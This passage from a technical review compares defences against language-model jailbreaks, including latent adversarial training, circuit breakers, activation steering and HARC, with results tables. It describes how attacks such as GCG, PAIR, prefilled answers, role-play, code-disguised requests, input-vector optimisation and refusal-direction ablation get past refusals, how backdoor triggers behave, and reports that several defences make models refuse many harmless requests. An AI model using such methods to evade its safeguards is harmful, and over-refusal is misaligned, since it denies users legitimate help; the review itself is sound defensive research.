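Suppose the model's refusal currently depends on the first number in the two-number example. LAT's search will then lower that number, which is roughly what ReFAT does by formula. If training makes refusal depend on the second number instead, the next search will target that one. Fail-closed alignment achieves something similar with an explicit list of directions. LAT keeps no such list, but its search can find a weakness again if it returns.

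Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) apply the disturbance earlier, to the vectors that represent the input tokens. Their method, CAT, is the one Yu and colleagues compared with ReFAT. The disturbance then passes through every layer, so the network can produce each resulting state from some set of input vectors, although those vectors may not correspond to real words.

### What the first results showed

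Casper and colleagues tested an image classifier against 18 types of attack that it had not trained on. They plotted accuracy on normal images against accuracy on attacked ones and compared the areas under the curves formed by the best trade-offs. Latent adversarial training (LAT) enlarged this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. On a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was only about 1%.

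Sheshadri and colleagues tested chat models. Their judge was a version of GPT-4o with instructions for grading jailbreaks, and the results for Llama 3 8B are averages over three training runs:

| | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (optimised tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
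| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement, except against PAIR. The last column combines disturbances inside the model with disturbances of the input vectors. There is no Llama 3 version with only input disturbances, so the table cannot show how much the internal ones contribute. Sheshadri and colleagues made that comparison on Llama 2 7B, where the combination was more robust on average than input disturbances alone. From reading the replies, they also estimate that in some cases most of the successes counted by the judge were false positives, so the true success rates may be lower.

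The near-perfect figure for harmless requests has held up less well. The test requests imitated the style of the harmful ones, but GPT-4 wrote them, and refusals were counted by searching for stock phrases. In Coalson and Hong's later comparison on XSTest, LAT models refused far more harmless requests.

Counted in passes through the model, LAT took about nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as much. On Llama 2, the LAT version matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the hardened Llama 3 by hand, getting harmful instructions from it by embedding the request in an innocent-sounding question about history.

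Backdoors test more strictly whether LAT can repair a failure that nobody has found. A backdoor is a trigger, planted during training, that makes a model answer harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with known backdoors and trained them to prefer harmless answers, without using the trigger phrases. They then added the triggers and scored the answers with a reward model, where a higher score means a safer answer. For one model, ordinary preference training raised the score from −12.9 to −8.7, while adding LAT raised it to 2.7. Results for the other four were similar.

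This is good evidence that a search through activations can find failures that the training prompts do not trigger. But the method is not reliable. Casper and colleagues had found that some configurations of both LAT and ordinary adversarial training made a language model more sensitive to its backdoor.

### How large the disturbance should be

The bound ε is the hardest setting to choose. In the example, the harmful request is at (3.8, 2), and the model refuses when the first number is above 2. A bound of 1 lets the search reach (2.8, 2), where the model still refuses, so training on that state teaches it very little. A bound of 2.6 reaches (1.2, 2), close to where the jailbreak landed. A bound of 10 reaches (−6.2, 2). If no prompt can produce that state, training prepares the model for a failure that will never happen, and to refuse there, the model may have to react to faint signs of harm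 that also appear in harmless requests.

Casper and colleagues point out that some internal states can't be produced by any input. They consider it useful, up to a point, to search these states too, because developers test too few inputs and searching too many states compensates for that. To keep the search from straying too far, they clip the disturbed activations to the range of the undisturbed ones in the same batch. If the lowest value in the batch were about 1, clipping would raise the −6.2 in the example to about 1. But even when each number is within its usual range, the combination may be one that no prompt would produce.

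*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, which presents a variant of LAT, measured the trade-off by training Qwen 2.5 7B with disturbances of different lengths. As the length rose from 5 to 15, the disturbances drew out more harmful and more varied answers, and the trained model became much more resistant to jailbreaks. Beyond 15, the answers became less harmful but even more varied, which suggests that the disturbances had begun to derail the model. The trained model also became slightly easier to jailbreak and refused more harmless requests.

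The best length differs between models. The same work used 15 for Qwen but 1.5 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, probably because typical activations are longer in some models than in others.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, therefore choose the size from the model's own behaviour. When a small vector enters an early layer, the shift it causes in a later layer is nearly proportional to its size. As the vector grows, that rule breaks down. They measure the breakdown by

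ρ = √( E[ ‖Δh − R·Jv‖² / ‖R·Jv‖² ] )

Here v is a direction of length one, R is the size of the disturbance, Δh is the actual shift in the later layer and R·Jv is the shift the proportional rule predicts. E averages over directions. If the rule predicts (−2, 0) and the actual shift is (−1, 1), the error is (1, 1), which has length 1.41, so ρ is about 0.71. They pick values of R for which ρ lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Below that range, the disturbance rarely changes the model's behaviour, and well above it the output turns into nonsense.

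This gives every model a comparable scale, but it doesn't test whether a prompt could produce the state. A developer could instead measure how far known jailbreaks move the activations and set the bound slightly above that distance. The method would then depend on known attacks again, but only for the size of the bound.

### What happens to the refusal direction

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original, one trained with Casper and colleagues' untargeted LAT in the fourth layer, and one trained on disturbed input vectors. For each version, it took the differences in activation between 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones and split them into perpendicular components. In the original model, the first component explained 49% of the variation and the second 5%. After LAT, the figures were 54% and 20%. The model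 trained on disturbed input vectors stayed closer to the original, at 44% and 5%.

With each model's own refusal direction removed, the LAT version refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original and 38.1% for the version with disturbed input vectors. LAT clearly gave no protection against this removal, but there is only weak evidence that it made the model weaker than the original, because the two differ by only 18 requests and their confidence intervals overlap. The direction from the LAT version also suppressed refusal best in the other two models, which suggests that it is a cleaner estimate of something all three share.

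One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that LAT rewards a strong signal. If training moves harmful requests from 3.8 to 8 in the two-number example, a disturbance of length 2.6 can no longer bring them below 2. The model can then resist these disturbances without any backup for the first number, so ablation, which removes the whole signal whatever its size, works as well as before. Yu and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B fit this account. After LAT, suffixes succeeded only 9% of the time, but removing the direction still succeeded 45% of the time.

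This weakness may not matter when attackers can only send prompts, and Casper and colleagues state that they did not design LAT to stop attackers who can alter activations. The weakness matters more for open-weight models, and it means that surviving a bounded search does not show that refusal has become redundant. The study covers only one model from 2023 and one setting of LAT, so the targeted version may behave differently.

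### Searching for several failures at once

Targeted LAT trains on one harmful answer per request, usually one that complies directly. Real jailbreaks also produce answers written as fiction, as code or in other languages. Target-free LAT uses no harmful answer and instead searches for 64 directions that change the model's behaviour in different ways.

It adds each direction v to the activations in layer 10, at every token, and records the resulting shift in layer 20. Averaging this shift over eight harmful requests gives a vector c for each direction. The search then adjusts all 64 directions together to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix C whose columns are these vectors:

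‖C‖* = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ

The σs are the singular values of C, which measure how far its columns extend along perpendicular axes. Suppose two directions both cause a shift of (3, 0). The nuclear norm is then about 4.2. If one causes (3, 0) and the other (0, 3), the norm is 6, although each shift has the same length as before. The norm is therefore higher when shifts are large, consistent across requests and different from one another.

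This objective finds harmful outputs without measuring harm, because the model initially refuses the requests and a large change in its behaviour often means that it answers them. In one run, random starting directions produced a harmful output 17% of the time, rising to 67% after nine updates. The set of directions became much less varied after the first update but later recovered most of its variety.

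In the outer step, the model learns to refuse harmful requests under all these disturbances. With the same disturbances applied, it also learns to answer harmless requests as the original model did. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed only the harmful requests, as did Yu and colleagues, so a model trained their way could learn to treat the disturbance itself as a reason to refuse. Target-free LAT removes that shortcut, which may be one reason it caused less over-refusal on two of the three models tested.

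The table below gives StrongREJECT scores for seven attacks. The score measures how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, from 0 to 100, not the percentage of attacks that succeed. The first column gives the average of the published scores, and the last gives the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests in the OR-Bench test set that were refused.

| Model and training | Average over seven attacks | Request disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
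|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Target-free LAT | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| Target-free LAT | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

The attack that disguises requests as code is the most informative. Targeted LAT, ReFAT and DeepRefusal hardly affected its score, while target-free LAT cut it by more than half on every model. Some of the 64 directions made the model answer in code, so training had covered this kind of failure without any example of the attack. Target-free LAT was less effective against TAP, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request. TAP's scores were 6 to 12.

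Searching for 64 directions takes about as long as finding one disturbance with targeted LAT, because the search runs all 64 in parallel. This works out to 0.012 seconds per direction, compared with 0.85 seconds for targeted LAT, but the parallel search needs roughly 64 times the memory for activations.

The published tests did not include attacks designed to get around the defence. The over-refusal figures may also understate how often the model refuses harmless requests, because some of the harmless training requests came from OR-Bench, the same source as the test requests, though the requests themselves were different. A more basic limit is that each disturbance adds one fixed vector to the activations, while a real jailbreak may change different tokens differently.

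### Simulated jailbreaks for a defence outside the weights

Chen, Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on target-free LAT, use a similar search to train a defence that corrects activations while the model runs, instead of changing the model's weights.

They started from a weakness in AlphaSteer, which learns such corrections from examples of jailbreaks. When they trained AlphaSteer only on optimised suffixes for Mistral 7B, it scored 8.8 against suffixes but an average of 32.3 against five other attacks. To avoid depending on jailbreak examples, they simulated jailbroken activations by adding one of 512 learned directions to the model's activation for a request it refuses.

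The defence is a small network f that assigns a height to every activation. Training gives refused requests a greater height than everything else. It also makes the landscape nearly flat around harmless activations and steep around simulated jailbroken ones. When the model runs, the defence takes 20 small steps uphill:

h ← h + η ∇f(h)

Here η is the step size and ∇f(h) points in the direction in which f rises fastest. The gradient is near zero at harmless activations, so they hardly move, while jailbroken activations move towards the region of refusal. Training alternates between searching for simulated states where the gradient is too small to correct them and updating the network to make the gradient larger there.

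Across six attacks, the new method's average StrongREJECT scores were 4.0 on Llama 3 8B, 5.3 on Mistral 7B and 4.5 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AlphaSteer, which was trained on examples of all six attacks, scored 5.4, 5.9 and 4.5. The new method's advantage is small, but more importantly, it needed no attack examples. The abstract describes the results as attack success rates "mostly below 5%", but the figures are StrongREJECT scores, and 10 of the 18 are below 5.

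Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested their defence on Mistral with suffixes optimised against it. These suffixes raised the score from 7.1 to 12.6, and also optimising them to find flat parts of the landscape raised it to 15.5. The score without the defence was 63.3. The test used only one family of attack, so rewriting or role-play designed around the defence might be more effective.

The defended models still refused too many harmless requests, rejecting 17% to 23% of those in OR-Bench, compared with 2% to 7% for the original models. Taking more steps made the models harder to jailbreak but also made them refuse more harmless requests. Anyone running an open-weight model could also leave the correction out, which is not possible with a defence trained into the weights.

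Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how much of each simulated state lies in the ten main directions of real jailbroken activations, to show that the simulated states resemble real jailbreaks. This overlap grew during training as the defence improved. But they calculated it from the 20 simulated states closest to each attack, so it shows that some states came near real jailbreaks, but not how much of the real range the simulated states cover. The researchers expect poor coverage of ciphers and encodings such as Base64, which may put the model into states that adding a fixed direction to a plain request can't reach.

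### Circuit breakers

All the methods so far teach or steer the model towards refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead target the internal states that the model has to pass through to write harmful instructions, whatever jailbreak a person uses. If training makes those states unusable, the jailbreak should fail even after the model has begun to comply.

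Their method, representation rerouting, needs two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful answers, and the retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training repeats these steps:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and train a second copy by adjusting small matrices added to its weights.
2. Run both copies on text from the circuit-breaker set and record their activations at chosen layers (10 and 20 in Llama 3 8B).
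3. Compute the rerouting loss, which is high while the two copies' activations point the same way.
4. Run both copies on text from the retain set and compute the retain loss, which is high if their activations have drifted apart.
5. Update the second copy to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

With h for an activation in the frozen copy and h′ for the one in the copy under training, the losses are

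L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful answers

L_retain = ‖h − h′‖ on harmless text

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. Training begins with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on the rerouting and retain losses. The retain loss needs no weight at the start because the two copies are identical then, which makes it zero.

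Suppose a harmful answer gives the activation (3, 4) in the original model. The second copy also starts at (3, 4), so the cosine similarity and the loss are both 1. If training turns the activation to (4, −3), it is at right angles to the original and the loss is 0. The max function stops training from pushing it further towards the opposite direction. On harmless text, an activation that drifts from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4) adds a retain loss of 0.5, so training pulls it back.

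Neither loss depends on a refusal, so the method needs no refusal text. The later layers have learned to continue a harmful answer from activations like (3, 4). When the activations are at right angles to the original, these layers no longer receive the signal they need, and the model typically produces incoherent text. Zou and colleagues suggest steering these states towards refusal as a later improvement. They added refusals to the retain set for Llama 3, but only to preserve the model's existing refusals. Leaving them out of the retain set made the model harder to jailbreak but reduced its general ability.

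Safety-trained models rarely enter harmful states when they see a harmful request, because they refuse. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some training examples, leaving only the harmful answers, which put the model in the state it would reach after its refusal had failed.

### How well rerouting worked

Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with the original models and, for Mistral, with R2D2. The judge was HarmBench's classifier, and they checked its decisions by hand:

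| | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, R2D2 | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
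| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, the attack it was trained on, but much worse against PAIR and prefilled answers. The result for prefilled answers supports Zou and colleagues' explanation most directly. In Llama 3, the activations began to turn away from their original direction while the model was still processing the prefilled harmful opening, before it had generated any text.

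PAIR remained the strongest prompt-based attack against both models, possibly because its rewritten requests draw out answers that differ from the harmful texts used in training, although the study did not check this. Models trained on a single category of harm resisted attacks best in that category and in similar ones. Developers therefore still have to anticipate the kinds of harmful answer a model might give, though they no longer have to anticipate the attacks.

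Zou and colleagues also tested a monitor, a small classifier trained on the same two sets of text, which stopped the model whenever it flagged a token of the answer. On five of the tests, the monitor reduced the average attack success rate against Llama 3 from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from acting on activations throughout the answer, whether by training the model or by monitoring it. The comparison favours the monitor somewhat, because none of the attacks was designed to evade it.

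### Attacks on the input vectors, and later tests

One of the ten tests optimised the vectors that represent the input tokens and succeeded on 15.7% of requests with Mistral and 9.6% with Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) later reached 100% success against circuit-breaker models by attacking the input vectors.

This contradicts Zou and colleagues' strongest claim, that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. The model still had that ability, and an attacker who controls the vectors could use it. Zou and colleagues' two figures were evidently low because the particular attack was weak. Anyone who downloads the weights can set these vectors freely, so circuit breakers do not make it safe to release the weights of a model that contains dangerous information.

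The result has less direct consequences for attackers who can only write prompts. Llama 3 8B represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, so an attacker who controls the vectors for 20 tokens can adjust 81,920 numbers continuously. Someone typing a prompt can only choose among the fixed vectors in the model's vocabulary, so a successful set of vectors usually corresponds to no text. The result shows that an attack on the vectors exists, but not how hard it would be to find a prompt with the same effect.

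If circuit breakers had withstood strong attacks on the input vectors, they would very probably have withstood prompts too, since every prompt is also a set of input vectors. Because they did not, their robustness to prompts has to be judged from tests with prompts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues later tested both circuit breakers and LAT against six families of prompt attack, including suffixes, rewriting and long templates:

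| Model and training | Average StrongREJECT score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 14.9 | 7.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9 | 49.0% |
| LAT | 5.1 | 38.4% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 59.7 | 1.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 83.3% |
| LAT | 6.7 | 32.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 33.3 | 4.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 5.7 | 35.5% |
| LAT | 5.8 | 28.3% |

Circuit breakers resisted these prompts well, and on Llama 3 they had the lowest average score of any method in the comparison, including Chen, Wang and colleagues' own. But they also led to refusals of 83.3% of the requests in OR-Bench, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. Zou and colleagues had reported that, with circuit breakers, Llama 3 refused 6.2% of requests from a collection of real conversations and Mistral refused 3.4%. A higher rate is expected on OR-Bench, but refusing this often would make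 the model useless for many legitimate questions about medicine, crime or security.

The exact sizes are uncertain. Chen, Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they had GPT-4 classify every answer as refusal or compliance, so it is unclear how they counted the incoherent text that a circuit breaker can produce. Their figure for LAT on Mistral is also 32.3%, compared with 4.7% in the target-free LAT evaluation for the same model and test set, perhaps because the two papers trained LAT differently. It is therefore safer to compare results within each table than across the two.

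The six families also leave out multi-turn escalation, and Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations. Someone who spreads a request over several harmless-looking questions may never need an answer that resembles the texts in the circuit-breaker set.

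## When a model recognises harm but does not refuse

LAT and circuit breakers can work even if nobody knows whether a jailbroken model failed to recognise the harm in a request or recognised it and answered anyway. A more targeted fix is to train the model to refuse whenever an internal harm signal is present, which is possible only if that signal survives the jailbreak. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) showed that researchers can measure the harmfulness and refusal signals separately because they are clearest at different tokens. In this research, a model "recognises" harm if its activations on harmful requests differ consistently from those on harmless ones.

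### Two signals at neighbouring tokens

Most studies of refusal, including the one by Arditi and colleagues, measure activations at the template tokens, the markers that chat software inserts after the request. Zhao and colleagues compared the last template token with the last token of the request. By both points, the model has read the whole request.

They first deleted the template tokens after the request and gave plain harmful requests to three models from 2023 and 2024. The models refused less often:

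| Model | Refusal rate with template tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The template tokens evidently help a model refuse harmful requests. But part of the drop may simply occur because the prompt no longer looks like a finished chat turn without these tokens, so a model may continue the text instead of replying to it.

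Zhao and colleagues then examined requests that the models had handled wrongly. At each of the two tokens, they averaged the activations on refused harmful requests and on answered harmless ones, and scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

At the last token of the request, the hidden states of harmful requests that the model had answered still resembled the average for harmful requests, and those of harmless requests that it had refused resembled the average for harmless requests. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and the hidden states grouped by whether the model refused the request. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

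The result for harmful requests at the earlier token is weaker than it looks. For that token, Zhao and colleagues appear to have counted a request as answered if the model answered it without the template tokens. The model would normally refuse many of those requests, so it is unsurprising that their activations resemble those of refused ones.

The difference of means gives the harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and the refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity averaged only about 0.1.

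### The reply-inversion test

Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals for 94% of these requests and the refusal direction for 100%, each at its most effective layer. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising more harm would lead the model to agree instead of refuse.

They added a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The test on a harmless request, such as how to turn off the lights, then works as follows:

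1. Without any intervention, the model replies "No".
2. Add the harmfulness direction. If it represents harm, the reply should change to "Certainly".
3. Add the refusal direction instead. If it only pushes the model towards declining, the reply should remain "No".

Qwen2 behaved as predicted in both cases. On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 gave similar results. An intervention that only made the model more likely to decline could not have produced "Certainly", so these results are good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses the request.

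The comparison was slightly uneven because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but the refusal direction to every token, including those just before the reply. Adding the refusal direction just before the reply could have directly favoured the word "No" and hidden a change in the model's assessment. However, they also tried adding it only to the earlier tokens, where it had almost no effect, and this fairer comparison supports their conclusion too. They also worded the question differently for some models, because these small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

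Models probably represent harmfulness along more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction for each category of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions. Subtracting the hate and violence harmfulness direction changed the model's reply to every request in that category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed 32% of those replies, and subtracting the average of all the categories' harmfulness directions changed 52%. A defence that relies on one general harmfulness direction could therefore miss some kinds of harm.

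### Harm signals that survive

Fine-tuning can remove refusal while leaving the harm signal in place. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores measured at the end of those requests hardly changed.

They used this finding to build a monitor called Latent Guard, which averages the harmfulness score s over all the layers and flags a request if the result is positive. On successful jailbreaks that used persuasion, it flagged 41.6% to 75% of prompts, depending on the model. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, flagged at most 17.8%. On optimised suffixes, Latent Guard flagged at least 91%. Persuasion evidently weakens the harm signal itself in many cases, which is consistent with Ball and colleagues' work on perceived harmfulness.

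The monitor also depends heavily on its examples. On a moderation test set from OpenAI, the versions built on Llama 3 and Qwen2 caught only 20% to 53% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples, such as 50, from the category being tested raised this to between 83% and 96%. These figures don't measure how many harmless texts the improved monitor would flag.

### Mapping jailbreaks by both signals

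*HARC* (July 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities, places three kinds of jailbreak on a plane with harmfulness on one axis and refusal on the other. The team also measured both signals during the first 32 tokens of the answer. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they found this pattern:

| Prompt | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
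|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona attack | High | Low | High |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | Below harmless requests | High | High |
| Request disguised as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

For the persona attack and PAIR, the harm signal is strong once the model starts writing a harmful answer, even if it was missing from the prompt. The team argues that the signal then comes too late, because the model is already committed to complying. They infer this from the order in which the signals appear, and did not test whether strengthening the signals partway through the answer would stop it.

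The recovered refusal signal is also weaker than it may sound. The team computed the refusal direction during an answer by subtracting the average activation in harmful answers from the average in refusals, so harmful answers must score lower than refusals along it on average. The plot also shows each group at the token where its signals peak, which exaggerates their strength over the whole answer.

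PAIR is the hardest case to explain, because it is unclear why the model answers if the prompts activate the refusal direction. Perhaps the model refuses only when both signals are strong, or a late layer is a poor place to measure refusal. Yu and colleagues had found the opposite in three older models, where successful PAIR prompts weakened the refusal signal. The attacks are also less clearly separated on the map for Qwen 2.5 7B, where both the persona attack and PAIR left moderate to high values on both axes.

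### How HARC links harmfulness to refusal

The method, also called HARC, fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests activate both directions. An attacker who suppresses one should then have to suppress the other as well. Training has five steps:

1. Compute four directions in each layer, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. Two are Zhao and colleagues' directions in the prompt. The other two compare average activations during answers: harmful answers minus harmless ones for harmfulness, and refusals minus harmful answers for refusal.
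2. Choose the layers in which harmfulness and refusal are most distinct.
3. Draw equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and train small matrices added to the weights so that harmful ones activate both directions and harmless ones activate neither.
4. In the same update, train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its original predictions on harmless ones.
5. Every 200 updates, recompute the directions and choose the layers again.

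For a harmful request, the loss in step 3 uses a margin m:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. The team set the margin m to 0.5. Suppose a request scores 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal, similar to a persona attack. The first term is zero because 0.6 is above the margin, and the second is 0.4, so the total loss is 0.4. Training then strengthens only the refusal signal, and the loss falls to zero once that signal reaches 0.5.

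For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalises any positive score. The same formulas apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, with the other two directions. The formulas raise both signals on the same requests but do not make one depend on the other. The team relies on training to link them.

To choose layers in step 2, the team multiplies four numbers:

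layer score = (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the answer) × |cos(harm in prompt, harm in answer)| × |cos(refusal in prompt, refusal in answer)|

Suppose the harmfulness and refusal directions have a similarity of 0.2 in the prompt and 0.3 in the answer, while the two harmfulness directions have a similarity of 0.7 and the two refusal directions 0.6. The score is (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3) × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.24. If the similarity in the prompt were 0.9 instead of 0.2, the score would fall to about 0.03. The score therefore favours layers where an attack can suppress one signal without the other. Training starts with the two highest-scoring layers and expands to four.

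DeepRefusal uses KL divergence for the term that preserves predictions on harmless requests, and gives it ten times the weight of each other term. The developers had found recomputed directions unstable, so they mix 70% of the old direction with 30% of the new one and rescale the result to length one, which smooths out sudden changes.

### How well HARC works

The team compares HARC with six baselines. One is the original model, and the other five are refusal training on the same data; DPO, which trains a model to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones; circuit breakers; RepBend, which pushes activations on harmful text away from their original values; and CAST, which adds a refusal vector while the model runs.

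Each harmfulness figure below is an average across four attacks: PAIR, persuasion, nested fiction and requests disguised as code. The paper labels these figures attack success rates, but they are average ratings from a judge, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–100. A score of 25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful, or that every answer received a 2, the rating for impartial general information. The capability column averages five tests.

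| Model and training | Requests disguised as code | Average over four attacks | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 35.0 | 43.0 | 10.9% | 66.8 |
| Refusal training | 45.5 | 15.7 | 23.9% | 64.7 |
| DPO | 15.7 | 6.7 | 48.8% | 64.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 27.7 | 12.0 | 11.3% | 66.6 |
| RepBend | 29.5 | 7.8 | 87.8% | 55.1 |
| CAST | 34.3 | 35.5 | 28.3% | 55.9 |
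| HARC | 29.0 | 9.2 | 3.5% | 67.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 41.7 | 63.2 | 9.1% | 71.4 |
| Refusal training | 50.5 | 25.7 | 33.9% | 63.0 |
| DPO | 39.7 | 32.4 | 16.5% | 70.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 39.2 | 50.9 | 5.7% | 70.1 |
| RepBend | 2.5 | 1.9 | 100% | 46.2 |
| CAST | 40.2 | 58.9 | 12.6% | 69.8 |
| HARC | 34.0 | 13.3 | 2.6% | 71.7 |

HARC lowered the average score by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. RepBend scored lower than HARC on both models, and DPO did on Llama, but both methods refused far more harmless requests. HARC's advantage is therefore that it combines fairly strong resistance with little over-refusal and no loss of capability.

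*HARC* reports a lead over circuit breakers that is small on Llama and probably overstated on Qwen, where its circuit breakers worked poorly even after retuning. Chen, Wang and colleagues got circuit breakers to resist prompt attacks on the same Qwen model, although their version also refused many harmless requests.

The team also trained versions without some of the losses. The table below averages three attacks, leaving out nested fiction:

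| Losses used | Llama 3.1 8B: attack score | Llama 3.1 8B: XSTest refused | Qwen 2.5 7B: attack score | Qwen 2.5 7B: XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal text only | 18.0 | 23.9% | 31.2 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text and KL | 23.3 | 6.5% | 40.0 | 9.6% |
| Both, plus loss in the prompt | 12.0 | 3.9% | 14.7 | 5.7% |
| Both, plus loss in the answer | 11.3 | 7.8% | 21.7 | 10.4% |
| All losses | 12.0 | 3.5% | 17.3 | 2.6% |

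Raising the two signals cut the attack score by roughly half or more compared with using refusal text and the KL term alone. The KL term accounts for most of the reduction in over-refusal. Adding the loss in the answer to the loss in the prompt did not lower the average attack score on either model, although the loss in the answer was meant to catch attacks that hide harm in the prompt. This may be partly because the training set pairs harmful requests with refusals, so this loss seems to act on refusals rather than on harmful answers in progress.

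HARC was least effective against requests disguised as code. The team attributes this to these prompts being almost at right angles to both directions, which they say leaves the loss with almost no gradient. This seems wrong, because the gradient of a cosine similarity with respect to the activation h has length √(1 − cos²) / ‖h‖, which is greatest at right angles. A prompt that scored zero on both directions would also have a loss of 1, compared with 0.4 in the earlier example. A more likely reason is that the training set contained no such prompts, so HARC never applied its loss to them. The team suggests adding disguised requests to the examples used to compute the directions, but they may need to be added to the training examples too.

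HARC also worked on larger models. The average over four attacks fell from 61.8 to 6.4 on Llama 3.1 70B and from 52.3 to 14.8 on Qwen 2.5 72B. But over-refusal rose at this size. On CoCoNot, a second set of harmless requests, Qwen 72B refused 2.7% before HARC and 14.8% after.

All these results come from black-box attacks, none of them adaptive, so it remains unknown whether someone who knew about the two directions could find prompts that suppress both. Someone with access to the weights can undo HARC with about 160 harmful training examples, compared with about 400 for circuit breakers. The team thinks HARC has low side effects but is easy to reverse because it changes such a small part of the model's activations.

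### Where role-play interrupts refusal

Role-play is a useful test because the harmful request often remains in plain language. The persona attack on HARC's map left the harm signal strong and the refusal signal weak, so something between them seems to fail. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tried to locate the failure in four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B.

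Researchers wrote four role-play templates and, for every harmful request, a harmless counterpart with the same topic and format. Models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without role-play, depending on the model and test set, but at most 10.4% with it, averaged over the templates.

To trace the signal, they computed the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests, once over the tokens of the request and once over the template tokens that introduce the answer. With r for this contrast without role-play and δ for the contrast with it, the share that survives is

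ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

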